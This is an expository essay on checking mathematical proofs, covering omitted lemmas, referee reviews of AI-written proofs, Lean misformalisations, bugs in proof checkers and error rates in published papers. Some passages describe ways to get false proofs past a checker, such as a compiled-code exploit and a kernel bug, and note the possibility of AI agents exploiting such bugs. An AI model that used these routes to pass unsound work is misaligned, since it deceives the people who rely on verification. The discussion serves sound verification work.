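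## Lemmas taken on trust in written proofs

Reviewers can run a program on an example and see whether it gives the right answer. They can't do this with a written proof, so they have to read it, and mathematicians expect readers to fill in many steps for themselves. Here is a short proof that if n is odd, then n² − 1 is divisible by 8:

1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. Therefore n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
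3. The product k(k + 1) is even.
4. Therefore n² − 1 is divisible by 8.

Step 3 is a small lemma stated without a reason. A competent reader can immediately see that it holds because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, call this an *expository omission*, meaning that the missing reasoning is easy to recover and the claim stays the same. A *gap* is a necessary step with too little justification for anyone else to verify it. An *error* is a false statement, an invalid inference, or the use of a theorem where its conditions don't hold.

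A proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n can write n = 2k + 1, so that n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and then use the lemma that k(k + 1) is even. If the author justified the lemma by saying that k is even, the justification would be wrong, since n = 3 gives k = 1, but the lemma and the theorem would still be true. If the author instead claimed that k(k + 1) is divisible by 4 and concluded that n² − 1 is always divisible by 16, the conclusion would be false, because 3² − 1 = 8. Both mistakes break the proof, but only the second gives other people a false theorem to use.

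### How much a proof leaves out

Computer-checked proofs give some idea of how much authors omit, because they must include every step. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) describes translating the mathematician Roby's published work from the 1960s into Lean, a language for such proofs. The unfinished project already had about 10,500 lines of new code.

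About 200 of those lines deal with a difficulty that Roby ignored. His definition refers to all the algebras over a given ring, but a collection of "all" such objects can lead to logical paradoxes. Roby also wrote an equals sign between two objects that correspond exactly but are not identical, and he never wrote out the correspondence. Both shortcuts were harmless, and a paper that spelled out every such detail would be almost unreadable.

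Students learn this habit early. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (van Bommel, 2018), a review of research on teaching proofs, describes a case study of one university instructor. The instructor nearly always wrote down the starting facts and the conclusion, but gave the reasons connecting them in only half of the proofs, and sometimes just said them aloud.

### How mathematicians read proofs

In 2011, Weber and Mejía-Ramos described two ways of reading a proof. Readers can zoom in, checking line by line that each step follows and filling in details. They can also zoom out to look at the main steps and how they fit together, which would help a referee decide which lemmas to take on trust.

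Van Bommel reports that Inglis and Alcock looked for both habits in 2012 by tracking the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they judged whether arguments were valid. The mathematicians spent more time considering whether each step followed from the one before, and the students spent more time on formulae. Neither group seemed to zoom out to look at the argument as a whole. Inglis and Alcock concluded that mathematicians check proofs differently from how they think they do.

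The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone judging a short argument has little reason to skim it first, but a referee with a 60-page paper has to plan where to read closely. An experiment on short arguments can't show how experts divide their attention over a long one.

Every mathematician in the experiment rejected the arguments that contained a clear mistake, while the undergraduates rejected them about half the time. The mathematicians and undergraduates gave similar verdicts on arguments whose validity was debatable. The mathematicians did much better with clear mistakes than the programmers did with silent defects.

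Someone who reads a proof to understand it, rather than to validate it, usually assumes that it is correct. Most readers of a published proof probably want to understand it, so even if thousands of people have read it, only a few may have checked it.

Even people whose task is to find errors can miss many of them. Van Bommel describes a study by Zerr and Zerr in which students reviewed 105 proofs written by other students. Of the 52 incorrect first drafts, the reviewers judged 38% to be correct, and they fully dealt with the problems in only 35%. Their suggestions would have introduced an error in only 2 of the 53 correct drafts. Zerr and Zerr suspect that students miss errors because they are used to seeing correct proofs.

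### Roby's misquoted theorem

Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández also describe a real error in Roby's work. It concerns *divided powers*, which are substitutes for the expressions xⁿ/n! in number systems where dividing by n! may be impossible. They are functions γₙ that obey the same rules as xⁿ/n!, such as

γ₂(x + y) = γ₂(x) + xy + γ₂(y).

In 1965, Roby published a construction of the *universal divided power algebra*, written Γ_R(M). Here R is a ring (a system with addition and multiplication), and M is a module, which is like a space of vectors that can be multiplied by elements of R. The algebra is easy to define, but proving that it has divided powers is hard because the same element can be written in many ways, and the rules for calculating γₙ might give a different answer for each.

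In the proof of his Lemma 8, Roby needed to know what happens to the algebra when the numbers change from R to another ring S. He had already proved the correct answer in an earlier paper:

S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗_R M).

The notation S ⊗_R M means M with its numbers extended from R to S, and ≅ means that the two sides correspond exactly. In Lemma 8, however, Roby quoted his result as

S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M).

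He had left out the extension on the right. He then used the incorrect formula to give Γ_S(M) its divided powers.

A simple case shows that the misquoted formula is false. Let R be the real numbers, and let S and M both be the complex numbers. M has two coordinates over the real numbers but only one over the complex numbers, so the left side consists of polynomials in two variables, while the misquoted right side consists of polynomials in one. The correct right side has two variables, matching the left.

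This mistake would have been easy to miss. The formula resembles a true theorem by the same author, and it is correct in some cases, for instance when S comes from R by setting certain elements to zero. Readers of this kind of algebra are used to authors leaving out obvious correspondences, and a missing "S ⊗_R" looks much like another harmless omission. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández note that most specialists treat these algebras as black boxes. Anyone who wanted to see how they work would have had to read more than 100 pages.

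The theorem itself is true. Roby gave another proof, and in 1978 Berthelot and Ogus sketched an argument that avoids the mistake. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández worked out a detailed version that keeps Roby's main idea of starting from a simpler case:

1. They begin with a number system that contains all fractions, where xⁿ/n! has its usual meaning.
2. They show that the divided powers still work in a smaller system without those fractions, for a module with a basis (a set of coordinates).
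3. They reach R, and then M itself, by setting certain elements to zero, and check that the divided powers remain consistent each time.

By December 2025, they had checked this construction by computer, except for one proposition about bases, which they assumed.

Mathematicians had meanwhile used the theorem to develop crystalline cohomology, which belongs to a family of tools used in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. None of that work had to change, because it relied on Roby's theorem, not on his proof of Lemma 8. His mistake was like claiming that k(k + 1) is even "because k is even".

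Other wrong lemmas can leave a paper's main result in doubt. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later reported errors. In one, Guillaume Rond found that his proof of Lemma 5 had ignored one of the two equations defining a set, and he wrote of his main result that "we do not know whether it is true". In another, a reader found a miscalculation in Giovanni Forni's Lemma 4.1, which Forni corrected without changing his main results. Someone who skipped both because they were only lemmas could not have known in which paper the main result depended on the lemma.

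### What referees found in AI-written proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians encountered in their own research. Four systems attempted the second batch of problems, which no leading model could solve when the organisers released them. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof.

Barkallah and colleagues used these reports to build a test for automated proof checkers. They started with 39 proofs and removed those by one system that made many errors per proof. They then kept only the proofs that every referee thought needed major revision or every referee thought essentially flawless. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' overlapping complaints into 24 distinct errors.

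Because of this selection, 13 out of 16 is not an error rate for AI-written proofs. The selection also excluded proofs for which only some referees asked for major revision. Those referees may well have disagreed about whether a flaw mattered, so these proofs would have been some of the most informative about routine steps. Proofs with only minor errors are missing too, so the 24 errors are probably more serious than a typical sample.

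For each error, the test set gives the faulty passage and a description, but it doesn't record whether the error is in a central idea, a routine lemma, a citation or a calculation. Going by the two examples that Barkallah and colleagues print, classifying the errors this way would probably take some judgement.

One error is an incorrect definition of an object from an existing theory. A reviewer might easily skim it, since definitions of known objects usually contain nothing new.

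The other example comes from a problem about whether a certain collection of geometric objects has a symmetry that reverses containment. If A lies inside B, then B's counterpart under the symmetry must lie inside A's. The AI-written proof ends by saying that the symmetry turns each containment around, "which is precisely the asserted reversal". The referees objected that the proof gives no calculation or argument for this. Going by its wording, a reviewer would call the sentence a routine last step, but it assumes a large part of what had to be proved.

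### Telling a checker which slips to ignore

An automated checker that flagged every missing step would reject almost every written proof, so people who build checkers tell them what to ignore. In their First Proof experiment, Barkallah and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to "verify every load-bearing step" but to accept skipped arithmetic, standard manipulations and slips that a careful reader could immediately repair. The model had to try to fill each gap before reporting it, and to report a mistake only if the conclusion or a later step depended on it or if the repair would need a substantial new idea or result.

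Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that a checker should be lenient, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare and wrongly rejecting one may lose a discovery. In one of their tests, an AI model judged each solution 16 times, and a single objection was enough to reject it. On problems from First Proof and the Putnam student competition, this rule rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions with each of two models.

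Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, first has a model list possible errors. A second stage labels each as unreal, minor or substantial, and only substantial errors count against the solution. Using the open model gpt-oss-120b and wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify caught 58% of the invalid First Proof solutions. Counting votes from repeated judgements caught 36% under the same limit. But OSVerify also searches each solution piece by piece, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from ignoring minor errors.

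Barkallah and colleagues' evidence is also indirect. Their method did worse than an ordinary AI checker on competition problems when they removed its final stage, which filters out false alarms and looks for errors that earlier stages missed. They didn't test the load-bearing rule on its own.

A checker who verifies only some steps has to know which ones the result depends on. The technician in the battery example had the same problem. Barkallah and colleagues reduce it by having a model rewrite the proof as separate blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and reasoning. Other blocks can use only a block's stated conclusion. A checker who finds a slip therefore only has to decide whether that block's conclusion still follows, without tracing everything that might depend on the slip. This works only if the rewritten proof is faithful to the original, and it doesn't help a checker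 who has only an ordinary proof.

The prompt also requires the checker to record how it filled each gap in a block it accepts, so a person can review its reasoning later. The rules are much stricter for theorems from other papers. The checker must find the exact wording of each one, confirm every condition, and make sure the proof's author hasn't overstated the result. A checker that did this properly would catch a misquotation like Roby's.

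The rule still has drawbacks. The prompt's claim that several acceptable gaps "do not compound into one" is right if all the gaps are harmless, but the checker's uncertainty about them does compound. If it fills 20 gaps, and each has an independent 98% chance of being as harmless as it looks, the chance that all 20 are harmless is only about 67%.

A checker may accept a proof that contains a false statement. If the proof wrongly says "because k is even", the checker could correct this in its own notes and pass the proof, since the repair takes only a few words. The theorem would still hold, but someone who later copied the false statement into another proof might make that proof invalid.

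### The ten proofs released by OpenAI

The evidence from OpenAI's published proofs is more reassuring. On 1 August 2026, the company announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It said an internal model had found the proofs and people had then written them up with the model's help. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on the results, at least one for each of the ten chapters, and found no surviving confirmed substantive error in any main result.

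The reviewers didn't check every step, however. The table gives examples from four chapters.

| Chapter | What reviewers found or checked | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main constant, signs and scaling | Reviewers did not derive all the estimates again |
| 7 | The reconstructed argument and its exponents | Some threshold and degree calculations were abbreviated |
| 8 | No confirmed error | Several analytic steps were too compressed to verify fully |
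| 10 | Both main results looked sound | Lemma 5.1 called an optimisation "direct" without showing the steps |

One reviewer of chapter 1 recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, but didn't rework the whole analysis behind it. Reviewers usually give most of their attention to the number that readers will quote. The two reviewers of chapter 8 disagreed about how much the compressed steps mattered, and one asked for minor revision while the other asked for major.

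Reviewers can also make the mistake. In chapter 6, Sienicki and Sienicki objected in an early report to a formula that seemed to have success and failure reversed. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, changing its meaning from failure to success. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

Sienicki and Sienicki helped run the review project and contributed to its reports, so they weren't independent of the work they assessed. They also point out that 18 reports don't mean 18 independent reviewers, and three chapters had only one report. OpenAI's computer-checked versions of the main results are separate evidence.

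Later research supports some of the conclusions even if a lemma is wrong. Chapter 7 is about how hard it is to find the point in a grid-like arrangement that is closest to a given point. OpenAI's result is that even getting within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance is hard, where n measures the size of the problem. Song has since proved the same for a factor of n^(1/8 − ε), for every ε > 0. If the two results use matching definitions and assumptions, Song's implies OpenAI's, and an error in chapter 7 would not undermine its conclusion.

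Outside work confirms less of chapter 4. In that chapter, OpenAI claimed an infinite family of objects that disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, while Zhou independently found a pair that disproves it. If chapter 4 had a serious error, the conjecture would still be false, but OpenAI's stronger claim would need a new proof.

Nie and colleagues got less favorable results when they used OSVerify to review the written proofs in 11 OpenAI preprints, each presented as solving a central problem in its field. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after corrections. It is unclear how many of these preprints overlap with the ten results from August, but the two findings are compatible, because a proof can contain real mistakes while its main result is true. OpenAI chose which results to announce, so its less successful attempts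 may well have had worse errors.

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify on a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. It found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. The AI rounds may have shared a blind spot, as Schwartz's three models did. But Nie and colleagues presumably reported this case because so many reviews had failed, so it is weak evidence of how often reviews miss such mistakes.

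## What people still have to read when a computer checks the proof

The proof checker Lean would have rejected Roby's misquoted formula, however natural it looked, because Lean accepts a step only if fixed rules of logic justify it. Mathematicians call a proof formal when a computer has checked every step this way. Writing one used to be very slow. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI systems began producing formal proofs of famous theorems in days, far faster than anyone could read them.

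### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. To write a proof, a person or an AI system mostly writes short commands that tell Lean to work out some of the logic. Lean expands these commands into a complete proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of it, so a faulty command can't make a false theorem pass.

To prove in Lean that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for odd n, an author must either prove that k(k + 1) is even or cite a theorem that Lean has already checked. Many such theorems are in Mathlib, a community library that, according to Hales, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. An author can leave a step unproved by writing "sorry", but Lean then lists "sorry" among the things the theorem depends on.

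This eliminates the unchecked remainder inside the proof. People still have to check four things:

- the statement, which may not say what its author meant
- the definitions used in the statement, and the definitions that those use in turn
- the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof
- the checking program, which may have bugs

The axioms are the easiest part to check. Lean has three standard ones, and a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, so a reader would immediately see any that the author had added. The statement is harder to check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and they look like the preamble that readers of a written paper skim to get to the argument.

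### A theorem about the clinic's battery

A *misformalisation* is a computer-readable statement that doesn't say what its author meant, so a valid proof of it proves the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic's technician wants a proof that the battery can run the refrigerator through any power cut of up to 10 hours. After losses, the battery supplies 2,400 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1,728 watt-hours, and the refrigerator uses 150 an hour. An AI model writes:

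```
theorem battery_lasts (h : ℕ) (limit : h ≤ 10) :
    1728 - 150 * h ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The first two lines state that if h is a natural number no greater than 10, the energy left after h hours is at least zero. The last line is the proof, which Lean accepts. The claim about the battery is also true, since 228 watt-hours are left after 10 hours.

The proof has nothing to do with the battery, though. ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. None of them is negative, so Lean's subtraction on them returns 0 whenever the true answer is negative. For example, 3 − 5 is 0. The last line only uses the fact that every natural number is at least zero.

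The same proof would work without the 10-hour limit. It would "show" that the battery survives a 100-hour power cut, when the true balance is −13,272 watt-hours. It would also work if someone replaced 1728 with 5, although a 5-watt-hour battery would run the refrigerator for only two minutes.

The technician could fix the statement by using integers, which include negative numbers, or by avoiding subtraction and writing 150 * h ≤ 1728. Lean would then accept a proof for cuts of up to 10 hours. It would reject any proof that put no limit on the length of the cut, because a 12-hour cut would leave the battery 72 watt-hours short.

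Other misformalisations are easier to detect. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Although it looks right, this version is false in Lean because all three numbers can be 0. Nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would eventually discover the mistake. The battery theorem is more dangerous because it is true but too weak, so it passes whether or not the thing it was meant to check is right.

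### A lemma that was too easy to prove

Something similar happened in January 2026 in PrimeNumberTheorem+, a project to formalise results about prime numbers, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026). The coding assistant GitHub Copilot had translated an inequality from a written text into Lean. Tao believes he didn't review the translation carefully enough, because it compiled and "looked" right. The AI system AlphaProof then proved the inequality very quickly.

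A contributor later pointed out that the statement used natural-number division in several places, which drops the remainder. As a result, 3/2 was 1, and the term n^(3/2) had become n. For n = 10,000, the term was 10,000 instead of a million.

Tao remarks that a person formalising the lemma might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy to prove, whereas an AI tool may not. People learn something about a statement by working through its proof, and they lose that information when they hand the work to a machine.

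He also calls the incident a minor speedbump, because the mistake would have been discovered when someone tried to use the lemma. In the battery example, suppose a later step relies on the refrigerator using at most 1,728 watt-hours. The faulty theorem doesn't imply this, so Lean would reject the step and the author would have to go back and fix the theorem. A misstated lemma can therefore delay a formal project without making its final theorem false.

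This protection depends, as Tao says, on the final theorems being stated correctly, since no later step in the project uses them. It also works only inside Lean, so someone who relies on the lemma's description in a written paper gets no such warning.

### How often statements are wrong

The best figures come from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, one of the top mathematics journals, but did not formalise the proofs. They checked the statements unusually thoroughly, first with an in-depth manual review and then by having Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for mistakes.

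| What the AI audits found | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Assumptions missing from the published paper | 7 |
| Mistakes in the team's own formalisation | 11 |

Of the 50 files, 11 (22%) still had a mistake after mathematicians with Lean experience had reviewed them. The team started with the easiest statements, and 36 of the 50 were in the lowest of five difficulty classes, so harder statements might have had more mistakes. But the paper doesn't say how serious the mistakes were, and some may have concerned only unusual cases.

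Before releasing the dataset, Browning and colleagues fixed everything the audits found, and no further misformalisations had been found by October. By then, people had submitted valid proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs are good evidence that those 40 aren't false, but they can't rule out that a statement is too weak.

The missing assumptions in the seven papers were mostly trivial. One theorem about random polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2 and needs n ≥ 3. Another needs a set to be non-empty. Specialists supply such conditions without thinking, but Lean requires them to be stated, so formalising a statement can also expose omissions in the original. The human reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers, including a constant defined as the "least" real number with some property when the author meant the greatest.

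FormalConjectures, a larger collection made up mostly of open problems, held 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The ratio of fixes to statements is 14%, which isn't an error rate because one statement may have needed several fixes and one fix may have repaired several statements. The count also leaves out mistakes that nobody has found, and people have had less time to check the newer statements. A collection with careful users could have more fixes than a worse one that few people read.

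### Short statements with long definitions

A one-line statement may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The meaning of the theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional cases on the list. He says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

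If a wrong definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and would have no valid proof. A valid proof therefore rules out that error, but it doesn't rule out extra entries. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, adding something that doesn't belong there makes the theorem weaker but no harder to prove, so reviewers with limited time should look especially hard for definitions that are too broad.

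### Bugs in the checker

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fitted in a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the trick. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running compiled code. For one function that cuts out part of a text, the two methods gave different results on an extreme input, so one could prove in Lean that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

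The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days later. The kernel was not at fault. The list of axioms behind the "proof" had a fourth entry, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. A reviewer who looked only at the check marks and didn't print that list would have been fooled.

A bug in July was more serious because it was in the kernel. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* how Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

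To guard against such bugs, users can export the finished proof and run it through a checker written by someone else. A false proof then has to get past both programs. Kumar's false proof got past both because he used a week-old version of an independent checker called nanoda, which had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed in the current version.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason for scepticism. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he compared keeping full proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because people had gone looking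 for those mistakes and nobody had been relying on a false theorem.

By October, Lean also came with a checker called con-leche that has its own correctness proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but users must still trust set theory and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. A second version is written in a different language, Rust, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. The verification is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof.

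These precautions matter more when an AI system writes the proof. Lean's official guidance puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. This is mostly a precaution so far, as Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

### What people checked in two very large proofs

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in August 2026, has about 13 million lines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a function connected with the prime numbers equals zero, followed in November and has 17 million lines. Reading the second proof at one line per second would take 197 days without a break. The table shows what people checked instead.

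| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A tool matched it to Mathlib's version | Two tools matched it to Mathlib's version |
| Axioms | The three standard ones | The three standard ones |
| Compilation | Anthropic's team and Buzzard | Dozens of people |
| Checkers | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche and others |

For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, teams of Claude agents wrote everything else, including 29,511 theorems on the way to the final one. Their platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the other theorems its proof used were true. When the platform marked the final theorem "Proved", one of the agents warned colleagues that an independent recheck was still needed.

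Under the platform's method, two theorems could each pass their own check by relying on the other, although neither had a proof. The recheck therefore recompiled everything from source and confirmed that the chain of theorems had no loops. It also confirmed that each proof matched its statement and used no extra axioms.

The agents also reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. If both had missed the error, Lean would still have rejected any attempted proof of the lemma, so the mistake would have wasted time but not undermined the theorem.

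Buzzard tried to compile the proof himself, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about it until he had seen it compile on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November took about a day to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. None of these requires anyone to read the proof, but someone does have to read the statement, which is one line of Mathlib. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

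A reader can check each condition. The numbers −2(n + 1) are supposed to be the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Since n starts at 0, the list correctly starts at −2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean's functions must have a value everywhere, much as its subtraction must return something for 3 − 5. The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement long before anyone had a proof, so they had no result to defend.

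*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks. The proof was written for Lean 4.33.1, which has the bug that Trail of Bits found, but the axiom list shows that the proof didn't rely on compiled code. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it couldn't handle one of the definitions.

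Some of this evidence isn't fully independent. Claude helped Alpöge find the proof and wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. This would be a concern if those were the only checks, but Lean's official kernel, nanoda, and several checkers that other people had contributed in different programming languages also accepted the proof.

### The paper that comes with the Lean code

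When a paper comes with a proof checked in Lean, readers still have to confirm that the proof is of the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader could wrongly assume it did.

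Even when the main theorem is the same in the written and formal versions, the proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI system that translates a written proof succeeds if the proof checker Lean accepts its translation, so it can replace a faulty step with a different one that works. This proves the theorem but leaves the error in the written proof.

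Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That result covers all possible texts, so it gives little idea of how often translations of real papers go wrong. A difference between the paper's proof and the Lean proof doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who borrows a lemma from the paper has to check that the Lean code contains it in the same form.

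Within about a month of the release, three papers in OpenAI's collection were retracted, all because of a sign error. None of the three had any Lean code.

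## Mistakes that passed review in published papers and reports

Most technical writing has no formal version that a computer could check, so errors that referees miss stay in the published paper until a reader finds them. Published work can therefore give some idea of how many errors escape review and how many of those matter.

### Errors that an AI checker found in AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from three leading AI research venues, the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The model checked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass removed suspected false alarms and marked the mistakes that seemed substantive.

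| Outlet | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Change over time | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.5 | 4.1 (2018) to 5.2 (2025) | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.7 | 3.8 (2021) to 5.9 (2025) | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.3 | 5.0 (2022–23) to 5.5 (2025) | 36.0% |

Only 19 of the 2,500 papers had no flagged mistakes. About 54% of the mistakes were in the mathematics, 31% in the text, 9% in tables or figures and 5% in cross-references. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase over time, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper.

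The researchers themselves then checked all 316 mistakes flagged in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263 (83%) and judged 86 of those to be substantive. Some false alarms came from the text extraction software, which in one case dropped a square root sign, much as a missing bar misled the reviewers of OpenAI's proofs.

These counts leave out mistakes the checker missed. After allowing for false alarms, it found an estimated 3.9 real mistakes per paper. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, the true average is about 6.5 per paper.

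### How many of these mistakes matter

Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, 86 were substantive. That share, about a third, is higher than in published papers in general, because the 60 papers came only from the about 27% of papers in which the checker had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake.

A rough correction from the published figures puts the substantive share of all confirmed mistakes between about 10% and 19%. The lower figure assumes that the other 73% of papers had no substantive mistakes. The researchers also judged 24 of the 187 mistakes that the checker had called minor to be substantive, and the higher figure assumes that the same proportion holds in the other papers.

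Even this may overstate how many mistakes affect a paper's results, because a mistake counted as substantive if it could confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way. One paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs of examples when it was about 0.3 million. Both the checker and the human reviewer called this substantive because it could mislead people, but neither said it changed the paper's results.

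A mistake in the appendix of a paper on optimal control invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The proof compared two methods of choosing an action by dividing one probability distribution by the other. One method spread its choices evenly over a continuous range, while the other always picked a single action, so the ratio didn't exist.

Other mistakes were harder to classify. Of the 100 that either the checker or the human reviewer called substantive, they agreed on only 62. For example, one paper falsely claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices (roughly, the matrix version of numbers that are never negative) must also be positive semidefinite. The checker called this minor and the human reviewer called it substantive. The human reviewers also disagreed among themselves. Bianchi and colleagues don't report how often, but they advise caution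 about the exact counts. To settle such a case, someone has to trace how the rest of the paper uses the false claim.

The share of serious errors would also be underestimated if the checker missed serious errors more often than small ones. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made 713 altered versions of accepted machine-learning papers, each with an error that invalidated a key claim. GPT-5 did best of five models, but its ten most likely guesses included the faulty passage only 39% of the time. Xi and colleagues filtered out errors that were too easy to find, so the 39% isn't directly comparable with the 60% above. Newer models would probably do better on both tests.

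### What human reviewers catch

Three experiments measured how many planted errors medical journal reviewers find. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted. For *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a made-up migraine treatment trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives the results for those minor errors.

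| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors reported | Minor errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 25% of all eight weaknesses | Not separated |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 34% | 23% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 29–34% | 17–22% |

Reviewers reported major errors about one and a half times as often as minor ones, but they still failed to report about two thirds of the major errors. In the migraine experiment, 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the results didn't support the conclusions.

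We can apply these rates to the 20-step example from the first section. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors in central steps and 20% of those in routine steps, nearly four fifths of the remaining load-bearing errors are in the central steps. This is only a rough guide, because the experimenters sorted errors by how much harm they did, not by how important the affected step looked, and a major error can be in a step that looks routine.

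Reviewers may also notice more errors than they report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer of a BMJ paper with eight planted errors described listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted. An experimenter would have counted the other five errors as missed.

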